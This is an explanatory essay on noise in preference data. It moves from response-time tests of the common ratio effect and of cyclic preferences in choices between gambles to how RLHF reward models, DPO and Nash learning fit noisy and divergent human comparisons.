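| Answers, fastest first | What they reveal |
|---|---|
| x x y x x y x x y x | A preference for x |
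| x y x y x y x x x x | A preference for x |
| x y y x x x x x x y | Nothing |
| y y y x x x x x x x | Nothing |

In the last row, the person gave their three y answers fastest. They may still prefer x, since they chose it 70% of the time, but they may also have a strong preference for y that a lopsided error usually hides. The test leaves the question open. (In practice, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the response times before checking the condition.)

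The condition works if the gap a person perceives on each occasion is the true utility gap plus an error that averages zero, and if a larger perceived gap, in either direction, produces a faster answer. The answers given within a time limit are then the ones for which the perceived gap exceeded a certain size, and counting them shows whether gaps that large favored x or y more often. If x is ahead at every time limit, the average perceived gap must favor x, and so must the true gap, because the errors average zero.

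The majority test uses less information, because it uses only the direction of the perceived gap. Suppose that x is truly better by 1 unit, and that the error is −2 with a 60% chance and +3 with a 40% chance, so it averages zero. The perceived gap is then 1 unit in favor of y 60% of the time and 4 units in favor of x the rest of the time. The person would pick y more often, so the majority test would give the wrong answer. In a typical set of ten choices ordered by response time, the four x answers would come first and the six y answers later. The lead would switch from x to y, so the timing test would not show which option is better.

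An error that is symmetric around zero rules out this problem because it is as likely to favor one option as the other. The majority test requires the error to have a median of zero, the timing test requires a mean of zero, and symmetry around zero gives both. If each gamble has its own independent error from the same distribution, the difference between the two errors is symmetric around zero, so the majority test is safe under the standard additive model.

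But we can't observe utility apart from the errors, so it is partly a matter of definition whether the mean or the median of the perceived gaps counts as the person's preference. If we use the median, the person in the example prefers y.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suspect that symmetric errors are not the norm. If errors were symmetric, one of the two options would always meet the timing condition, given enough data. Neither option met it in 10.5% of cases in their experiment, and in between 23% and 43% of cases in three other datasets. But a short series of answers can also fail the condition by chance, so these rates don't measure asymmetry directly.

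### What the response times found

In the experiment, 115 students in Zurich saw 18 pairs of gambles and chose from each pair 11 times, with other questions in between. Three sets of pairs tested the common ratio effect. In the first, students chose between a sure 16 Swiss francs and an 80% chance of 21, and between a 25% chance of 16 and a 20% chance of 21. Each set also had a pair with intermediate probabilities. The other three sets tested a related violation called the common consequence effect.

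In the 12 main pairs, the students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases. Even so, the timing condition revealed a preference in about nine cases in ten. The table covers the students whose answers revealed a preference in both pairs of a set.

| Set | Students | Preferred the gamble to a sure amount | Preferred the riskier gamble after scaling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 francs, or an 80% chance of 21 | 94 | 9% | 61% |
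| 19 francs, or a 72% chance of 27 | 95 | 12% | 65% |
| 11 francs, or an 85% chance of 14 | 97 | 14% | 52% |

Under expected utility, the last two columns should be the same, but in all three sets many more students switched toward risk than away from it. The method also rejected some apparent common ratio effects. One student picked the riskier gamble in 6 of 11 repetitions of a scaled-down pair, and the safe option in the matching pair. This would be a common ratio effect by a simple majority count, but the response times revealed no preference in the scaled-down pair.

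Two of the three common consequence sets gave a similar result. In these sets, the experimenters took away a large chance of winning that both options shared. Under expected utility, this should not change anyone's preference. In one set, students chose between a sure 17 francs and a gamble with an 80% chance of 17 and a 15% chance of 23. Without the shared 80% chance of 17, the choice was between a 20% chance of 17 and a 15% chance of 23. The share who preferred the riskier option rose from 37% to 52%.

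Eleven answers are too few to rule out noise for any single student, although Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that noise cannot explain these preferences. If we apply the condition to the raw counts, a student who was exactly indifferent and made symmetric errors would meet it for one option or the other about 45% of the time by chance. The method also assumes that faster choices reflect stronger preferences, which would not hold for a student who sometimes clicked quickly without reading.

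The group results are harder to attribute to noise. Luck would make indifferent students appear to prefer each gamble about equally often. Students who follow expected utility and prefer the sure amount should lean toward the safer gamble in the scaled-down pair, even if only weakly. In the first two sets, clearly more than half leaned toward the riskier gamble. A mixture of people with different preferences could produce this pattern in the pooled experiments, but not here, because each student answered 11 times.

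### A preference that depends on the numbers

The response-time and valuation results conflict less than they seem to. All three of the Zurich common ratio sets started with a chance of winning between 72% and 85% and divided it by four or five, so they stayed close to Kahneman and Tversky's original question. On questions close to that one, the valuations from the 900 participants also showed signs of the preference.

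*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading with a larger experiment, which collected valuations and choices from 2,102 people across 20 combinations of probabilities. This time the valuations did show a common ratio preference, which was stronger the more the experimenters scaled down the probabilities and disappeared in the two conditions with the least scaling. The choices led to the same conclusions, though with more noise. The team had used a pilot study to balance questions where noise would favor the effect against questions where it would favor the reverse.

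Earlier experimenters had mostly used designs in which the effect is strong. Of the 143 earlier designs, 48 used Kahneman and Tversky's exact probabilities. In those 48, the share of people showing the effect exceeded the share showing the reverse by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 19 points in the other designs. Noise probably inflates both figures.

The evidence suggests that many people have a common ratio preference when a sure or nearly sure gain becomes a long shot, and that noise in pairwise choices has made this preference look larger and more general than it is. McGranaghan and colleagues also find that people differ widely. They attribute about half of the variation in valuations to real differences in preference and the rest to noise.

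### Preferences that go in circles

If someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, the cycle could reflect their preferences or a mistake. A real cyclic preference would rule out expected utility and most of its rivals, because no utility function can produce one. But someone who ranks A above B and B above C, and makes a mistake in 10% of choices, will also give a cycle about 9% of the time. They would give the same cycle twice in a row less than 1% of the time, so repeating the questions helps distinguish cyclic preferences from mistakes.

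Researchers usually test choice probabilities instead of single answers. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also pick A over C at least half the time. Probabilities of 70%, 70% and 60% satisfy this condition but violate strong stochastic transitivity, which would require the last figure to be at least 70%. Additive noise of a fixed size implies strong stochastic transitivity, so these probabilities are evidence against that noise model. They are not evidence against a consistent ranking, because some pairs may be harder to compare than others.

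Tversky reported failures of the weak version in 1969. His five gambles ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each step added 1 in 24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as segments of a circle, so that people could hardly see the difference in chance between neighboring gambles. Some participants usually picked the larger prize when the gambles were neighbors but the better chance when they were far apart, which makes a cycle. Tversky had selected these participants in a preliminary session because they seemed likely to behave this way, so the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are.

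Even a failure of the weak version doesn't prove that a person ever had a circular preference. Suppose they draw one of three rankings at random for each choice, with equal probability: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. They then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Their majority choices form a cycle even though every ranking they draw is consistent.

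Michel Regenwetter and colleagues made this argument in 2011 and proposed a different test. If a person always draws a consistent ranking, then A must beat C whenever A beats B and B beats C, so

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

If a person chooses by drawing from a set of consistent rankings, and picks A over B and B over C 80% of the time each, they must pick A over C at least 60% of the time. Researchers who reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies concluded that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with people choosing this way. But the test is lenient, because if the first two rates are 70%, the person can pick A over C as little as 40% of the time and still pass. A person with a real but weak circular preference could therefore go undetected.

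Researchers can use response times to look for circular preferences without assuming that people draw from consistent rankings. If the timing condition reveals a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A from one person's answers, the average perceived gaps themselves form a cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that a companion paper from 2024 found such cycles in choices between gambles. As with the common ratio effect, the method can miss circular preferences when the response times are inconclusive, and a short series of answers can suggest a cycle by chance.

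## Learning a reward from comparisons of AI outputs

Economists usually ask each person dozens of questions about gambles and estimate a few numbers, such as how cautious the person is. AI developers collect thousands of comparisons of essays, answers or computer code from many people, often with only one judgment per pair. They then fit a model with millions or billions of adjustable numbers to these comparisons and use it to train an AI system, so a mistake about what people prefer can change how the system behaves.

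### From comparisons to a trained system

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called labelers first read a request and two outputs and pick the better output. The developer then fits a reward model, a neural network that reads a request and an output and returns a score, r. The Bradley-Terry model relates the gap between two scores to the probability that a labeler picks each output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that this is the logit model economists use for choices between two options, and that developers also fit it by maximum likelihood. If the network scores two outputs at 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted chance that a labeler picks the first is 69%. A labeler who picks the first adds −ln 0.69, or 0.37, to the total that the fitting procedure minimizes, and one who picks the second adds −ln 0.31, or 1.17.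 Because the network scores an output from its content, it can also score outputs that nobody has compared.

The developer then trains the system by trial and error to produce outputs with high scores. The scores become unreliable for outputs unlike those the labelers saw, so developers also penalize the system for moving far from where it started. In the form given by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, training maximizes the average of

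r(y) − β × ln[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the trained system produces output y, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best the system can do is to make

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β).

For example, if labelers pick A over B 70% of the time, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model is 0.85. If A and B were equally likely before training, training with β = 0.2 makes A about 69 times as likely as B.

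Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for an output's reward gives β × ln[π(y) ÷ π₀(y)] plus a constant. The constant is the same for every output to a given request, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The developer can therefore put the system's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the same model of the noise as before, and fit them directly to the comparisons.

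When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots in 2017, they used an early version of the procedure whose noise model included a tremble, a 10% chance that the labeler answered at random. They reasoned that people occasionally slip, however obvious the right answer is. The tremble limits how much a slip can affect training. If the network scores two outputs 6 points apart and the labeler picks the lower-scored one, that answer adds 6.0 to the training loss without a tremble but only 2.95 with one. With a tremble, no answer can add more than about 3, however large the gap. The standard formula today has no tremble, so a few careless answers on easy pairs can shrink large gaps between scores.

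### What the fitted scores mean

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what developers learn if people's choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. They start with the choice probabilities for every pair and make no assumption about how those probabilities arose.

The Bradley-Terry model can represent these probabilities only if the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 84% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this rule holds whenever the winner and loser in each record come independently from two separate sources. Suppose the winners' source produces A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the losers' source produces them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Among records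 that pair A with B, A wins with odds of 0.50 × 0.30 to 0.30 × 0.20, or 2.5 to 1. B beats C by the same odds, and A beats C by 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 squared. An output's score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the winners' source produces it to how often the losers' source does.

Some developers build datasets by pairing outputs from a strong system with outputs from a weak one and counting the strong system's output as the winner. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, although nobody has expressed a preference. If someone instead makes each winner by editing the loser, the two outputs are not independent and the model may not fit.

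When the model can't represent the choice probabilities, fitting it finds the closest Bradley-Terry probabilities, weighted by how often each pair comes up. More exactly, with unlimited data it minimizes

the sum over pairs of (share of comparisons) × D(true probability, fitted probability),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted probability predicts the choices than the true one does.

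The weights can matter a lot. Suppose that labelers pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C only 60% of the time. These answers are consistent with ranking A above B above C, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all three percentages. The table shows the results of fitting for three ways of choosing the questions.

| Questions asked | A over B | B over C | A over C | Score gap between A and C |
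|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A against B and B against C, equally often | 70% | 70% | 84% | 1.69 |
| All three pairs equally often | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0.83 |
| A against C ten times as often as the others | 56% | 56% | 61% | 0.47 |

The labelers behave the same way in every row, but the gap between A and C is more than three times as large in the first row as in the last. In the second row, all the fitted probabilities are wrong.

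The choice of which pairs to compare can even change the ranking. Suppose labelers pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. A beats both of the others, but if each pair is compared equally often, B gets the highest score because it wins more comparisons in total. The fitted probability that A beats B is then 46%. If the developer asks about A and B twice as often as about the other pairs, that probability rises to 52% and A ranks first.

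Collecting more data does not remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of choices that had the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, but only one set followed the model. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model and 6.6 for the other, even though the estimated scores were about equally close to the best-fitting ones in both.

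### Which comparisons teach the most

Pukdee and colleagues also show how the number of comparisons a developer needs depends on two properties of the data, margin and connectivity. The margin is the true gap in score between two outputs. An estimate of this gap puts the outputs in the right order if its error is smaller than the margin, so rough estimates are enough for pairs with wide margins.

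Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the outputs the developer wants to rank. If labelers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two groups, more answers of the same kind won't show whether A is better than C. A few comparisons of B with C would link the groups, but an error there would affect every ranking across them. A reward model can also link outputs through similar content, because what it learns from one output carries over to others like it. Pukdee and colleagues therefore define connectivity for a given type of model, and their upper limit on the estimation error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

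In simulations with 16 items, spacing the scores evenly while keeping their order widened the smallest margins. The models then ranked more pairs correctly, especially when data were scarce. Accuracy fell when the losing outputs came almost entirely from the very worst or very best items, which lowered connectivity.

They also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, which another reward model had relabeled. Here the margin is the gap the model learned, because nobody knows the true gap.

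| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety and have little connection to the general requests in the test. SHP does better despite its smaller margin, which supports the theory. But HH-RLHF does slightly worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times the connectivity, and the model trained on UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test data was similar to its training data. With only four datasets, the comparison illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

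### How consistent labelers are

Labelers often disagree. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports agreement of about 80% in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs of legal answers, compared with the 50% expected if labelers chose at random. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs, while AI systems acting as labelers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Similar AI systems may make the same mistakes, so their higher agreement doesn't mean that they are closer to what people want.

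Training labels can hide disagreement among the people comparing outputs. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts compare pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label, so a two-to-one split counts the same as a unanimous verdict.

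As with gambles, asking the same person the same question again would help separate errors from real differences between people. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases where one person had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They also examined 44 exact repeats, but had selected them because the scores differed. These results show that scores can be erratic, but they don't measure how often people contradict themselves when choosing between two responses.

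*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rate for choices. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT requests, and one response in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
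| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If every pair had the same choice probability, a rate of 68% would mean people pick their usual favorite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the sample is small, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. People could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may not have been reversals. Others may have been real changes of mind, since three days had passed.

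The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, almost as often as people repeated them, but this was still well below the best possible accuracy. A person who repeats an answer 73.9% of the time picks their usual favorite about 85% of the time, again assuming that every pair has the same choice probability. A model that knew everyone's usual favorite would therefore be right about 85% of the time. The repeat rate is lower because it compares two noisy answers, while a model's accuracy compares a prediction with only one.

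People can be more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), labelers rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the first. But they were rating similarity rather than preference, and one point is a wide margin on a five-point scale.

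Averaging noisy answers can still give reliable results. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected comparisons of different ways to place advertisements in AI responses, then repeatedly split the human data into random halves. The preferences estimated from the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97. However, averaging does not remove errors that most labelers share, and comparing the halves does not reveal them because they appear in both.

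### When a third of the labels are wrong

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested how well reward learning works when labels contain random errors. They used a large reward model in place of human labelers and treated its scores as the truth. For each of 1,000 requests, they made 300 pairs of responses, giving 300,000 comparisons. They labeled the pairs in two ways. In one version, the response with the higher score always won. In the other, they drew the winner at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of the labels.

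That is probably more noise than in the human datasets above. If two simulated labelers made errors independently at this average rate, they would agree on 55% to 66% of the pairs, depending on how the errors were spread across easy and hard pairs. The people who checked the legal answers agreed on about 80%.

Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on the labels, used them to select responses to new requests, and measured the quality of those responses with the original large model. They expected the best achievable gain to grow with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, because a developer cannot expect to do better than picking the best response the comparisons have covered. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M responses is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average.

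Without noise, the prediction explained 99.2% of the variation in the gains for the smallest reward model. With noise, it explained 95.1%, but gains proportional to ln M fitted about as well, so the noisy results don't determine the exact formula. Returns diminish under either formula. If the √(ln M) rule is right, doubling the data from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add only about 9% as much as the increase from 600 to 300,000 did.

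So reward learning can work despite a high error rate if the errors are independent and follow the curve that the reward model assumes. The simulation had one judge with one fixed set of scores, so it did not test what happens when labelers share a bias or the curve is wrong.

### Does only the order matter?

Choices between gambles give good reason to doubt that labelers' errors follow a logistic curve. People almost never pick a gamble that is plainly worse, and the amount of noise varies from pair to pair. People who compare AI outputs may behave differently, but nobody has shown that the logistic curve fits their choices better.

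A defender could reply that the curve's shape doesn't matter because a developer only needs to know which outputs are better. If labelers choose the better of two outputs more often as the gap between them widens, any rising curve should give the same ranking.

The reply is correct if a single symmetric, rising curve turns score gaps into choice probabilities for every pair and labelers compare all pairs equally often. An output with a higher true score then wins more comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a higher fitted score whatever the shape of the true curve. But the fitted order may be wrong if some pairs are noisier than others for reasons other than the score gap. In the earlier example, where B came first although A beat it 60% of the time, no single curve could have produced the three choice probabilities.

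A correct order isn't always enough, but it is enough for best-of-N selection, one of the methods that Aouad and colleagues used. The system writes N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Widening or narrowing the gaps between scores doesn't change which response comes first.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose β is 0.2 and A, B and C were equally likely before training. With the scores from the earlier table, the trained system would produce A 88% of the time and C about 1% if labelers had compared all pairs equally often. If they had compared A with C ten times as often, it would produce A 71% of the time and C 7%, although the order of the scores is the same. The developer could correct this particular difference by lowering β, because all the gaps shrank by the same proportion.

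Changing β cannot help when the noise model distorts some gaps more than others. Suppose labelers pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 94% of the time, and the developer doesn't ask them to compare A with C. The developer's current system always gives answers like B. The developer is considering a change that would make 80% of the answers as good as A and 20% as bad as C.

| Noise model | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C | Average effect of the change |
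|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.85 | 2.75 | 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 2.75 = +0.13 |
| Bradley-Terry with a 10% tremble | 0.96 | 4.49 | 0.8 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 4.49 = −0.13 |

Both models fit the answers perfectly and rank A above B above C, but the change is an improvement only under the first. The developer could ask for direct comparisons of A and C, but the first model predicts that A would win 97% of the time and the second predicts 95%, so it would take several hundred answers to tell the models apart.

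Decisions like this are common in training. A change that makes a system bolder may improve most of its answers slightly and make a few much worse. Since training maximizes the average reward, whether the change is worthwhile depends on the sizes of these gains and losses. The reply therefore works for picking the best of several responses to one request, but not for training a system when improving some answers makes others worse.

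Direct preference optimization has the same problem, but more severely. If a developer has only one answer for a pair, the observed choice rate is 100%, and the Bradley-Terry gap that fits it best is infinite. Raheja and Pochhi describe how this can lead to overfitting, as training keeps widening the gap by moving the system further from its starting point. A variant called identity preference optimization instead penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target of 1. With repeated answers, the best gap is then 2p − 1, where p is the choice probability, so an answer chosen 70% of the time gets a gap of 0.4 and one chosen every time gets a gap of 1. This replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which keeps the gaps finite but is still an assumption about how choice rates reflect strength of preference.

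### Using the time labelers take

Choices provide little information about the size of large differences in reward, so researchers have looked for other evidence, including how long people take to answer. Experiments that used response times to study the common ratio effect needed repeated answers from the same person, which reward datasets seldom have. Machine-learning researchers have instead adopted the drift diffusion model, a more specific model from psychology.

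In this model, a person gathers evidence bit by bit and answers when the balance in favor of one option reaches a limit. The evidence is noisy, but it drifts toward the better option at a rate v that depends on the strength of the preference. If the limits are at +1 and −1, and we choose the units of time so that the noise has a standard size,

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2v))

average time = tanh(v) ÷ v,

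where tanh(v) equals 2P(A over B) − 1. The first line is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2v. If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is also tanh(v), so dividing the average choice by the average time gives v.

| Score gap | A over B | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

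When the reward gap between two outputs grows from 0 to 1, the choices change a lot and the response time changes little. When it grows from 3 to 6, the choices barely change but the average response time falls by 45%. Response times are therefore most useful on pairs where nearly everyone picks the same output, since choices are least useful there.

The approach may be harder to apply to AI outputs than to short questions. A labeler comparing two long reports spends most of the time reading, and the model applies only to the time spent deciding. A quick answer can mean that one report is clearly better or that the labeler skimmed both. The limits may also differ between people, since someone who wants to be very sure will set them further apart and take longer on every pair. A developer would need to estimate each labeler's reading speed and caution before treating a fast answer as a sign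 of a strong preference.

### Training without a single score

All these methods give each output a score, which rules out preferences that go in circles. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) describes how circles can arise when someone compares options on several features and prefers whichever is better on most of them. A labeler who judges three answers this way on accuracy, clarity and brevity could prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

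| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Circular preferences can also appear when a developer pools answers from people who each rank the outputs consistently.

If people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time, and all pairs come up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. It then predicts a 50–50 split on every pair, although the actual split is 70–30.

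The alternative is to work with the choice probabilities themselves. Nash learning, named after the game theorist John Nash, looks for a system whose outputs would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with any other system's outputs. In the circular example, that system would produce A, B and C each a third of the time. For the labelers who pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%, it would always produce A, no matter how often the developer had asked about each pair.

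This independence from the choice of questions is an advantage over Bradley-Terry scores, but the result can be surprising. Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. If each pair were compared equally often, Bradley-Terry scores would put A first, because it wins the most comparisons. Nash learning would produce C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, because a system that usually produced A would lose most comparisons with one that always produced C. That is a reason to show people C if the aim is to win comparisons, but if the aim is to give people answers they like, A might be better for a person who sees only one answer.

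Such methods have mainly suited tasks that end after a few steps. Colaço Carr and colleagues extend them to long tasks, in which a system takes many actions and each one affects what it can do next. They prove that a system can do as well as possible by choosing each action based only on the current situation, although it may need to choose partly at random. They also show that the number of computing steps needed to find an exact solution grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions, which puts the problem in the same class of difficulty as ordinary reinforcement learning with a single score.

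Developers would still need a model of the noise. With one answer per pair, they can't observe the choice probabilities, so they have to estimate those probabilities with a model that generalizes from other pairs. Without repeated questions, they also can't tell whether an apparent circle comes from the labelers' preferences or from a few mistakes.

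## Pooling comparisons from people who differ

When each labeler answers only once, a 70–30 split between answers A and B could come from noise or from disagreement, as it could with gambles. The Bradley-Terry model infers the same score gap either way, but the developer should treat the two cases differently. If everyone slightly prefers A, the system should always produce A. If 70% firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, always producing A gives the 30% the answer they like less, and it would be better to find out who prefers which answer.

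### Fitting each person or fitting everyone

Economists can often avoid this problem by fitting a separate model to each person, as Carbone and Hey did with the 200 answers from each of Hey and Orme's participants. AI developers seldom have that much data from one person. LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI systems, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset. Aiyer and Shao's *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that this averages fewer than three votes per user. Large datasets are also often anonymous, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), so a developer may not know which answers came from the same person.

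*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise called low-rank reward modeling. The developer uses everyone's comparisons to fit a small number of shared reward functions, and gives each person a set of weights on them. A person's score for an output is the weighted sum of these functions, one of which might favor brevity and another detail. Each person's few answers then only have to determine a few weights instead of a whole reward model. The developer still has to know who gave which answer, and three answers per person would leave even a few weights very uncertain.

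Even a developer who knew everyone's preferences would have to choose how to combine them when one system must serve everybody. A developer who fits a single reward model to pooled data has made that choice, perhaps without noticing.

### What a pooled fit ranks first

Suppose that 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes errors. If labelers compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives B the highest score, even though A wins each of its comparisons with 55% of the vote.

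| Comparison | Share who pick the first answer | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 55% | 37% |
| A or C | 55% | 73% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

This happens because the best fit makes each answer's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. B's actual win rates are 45% and 100%, which total 145%, and its fitted rates of 63% and 82% have the same total. A's total is 110%. An answer with a higher score has a higher fitted chance of beating any given opponent, so the answer with the most total wins must get the highest score. Ranking options by total wins is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the eighteenth century.

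B is a reasonable choice because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. But as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here.

C's influence is harder to defend. Everyone thinks C is worse than B, so a well-trained system would never produce it. Yet B ranks first only because labelers compared it with C. If the developer dropped C from the dataset, A would come first with 55% of the vote.

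*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to conflict with this. They find that reward learning does follow the majority on every pair if only one person labels each comparison. This makes sense if each pair comes up only once, because the majority is then one person, and the model can reproduce any set of labels that doesn't form a circle. The result doesn't help when many people have compared A with B, as in the example.

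### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the Borda result holds for any kind of hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeler's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the labeler was following, and the random errors in Thurstone's model. The proof assumes unlimited data and that all pairs are compared equally often.

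Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the pooled fit still ranks options by average utility if the variation that hidden context causes around each option's average is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The ranking can depart from average utility when some options divide people more than others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose that the information costs 80% of users 1 unit of utility each and gives the other 20% a gain of 10 units. The average effect is

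0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2,

but 80% of the comparisons go against showing the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If the 20% gained only 2 units each, the average effect would be −0.4, and the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always rank options by average utility using only such comparisons, however many there are.

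The Borda count replaces each person's utility for an option with that option's rank among the others. A student who could not afford college without the grant therefore has no more influence than one who is slightly bored by reading about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can also be an advantage, since giving the most weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

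### Asking each person again

Noise can provide the missing information about how much people care. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 30% prefer B by 3 units. B has the higher average utility, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. But the first group picks A 73% of the time and the second picks it 5% of the time, so A wins about 53% of the comparisons. If each person answered the question many times, an analyst could estimate the 73% and the 5% separately, convert each to a utility gap, and average the gaps across people.

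Aiyer and Shao worked out how many repetitions this takes. If A wins W of a person's d answers, the obvious estimate of that person's gap is ln[W ÷ (d − W)], but this is infinite for anyone who always gives the same answer. One solution is to use

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W)),

where a bracket counts as zero if it has no terms. The average of this estimate approaches the true gap very quickly as d grows. In the example, with enough people, it puts B ahead once everyone has answered eight times. More generally, the number of repetitions has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the analyst wants to detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

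Another of their methods requires fewer answers from most people. A computer randomly draws the number of repetitions for each person, and the analyst gives extra weight to long opening runs of identical answers to make up for their rarity. In simulations with five AI systems to rank, people answered each task between 1 and 2.24 times on average, though a few had to answer many more times.

These results depend heavily on the noise model. Aiyer and Shao assume that everyone's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same known amount of noise, although people probably differ in how noisily they choose. They also assume that repeated answers are independent, but someone who sees the same two AI outputs eight times will probably remember their earlier answers. Averaging utilities only makes sense if people's units are comparable, and we cannot tell from their choices whether they are.

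### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that tries to detect disagreement instead of averaging it away. In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each output a range of possible scores. One version learns a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, for each output, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ([μ_A − μ_B] ÷ √[σ_A² + σ_B²]).

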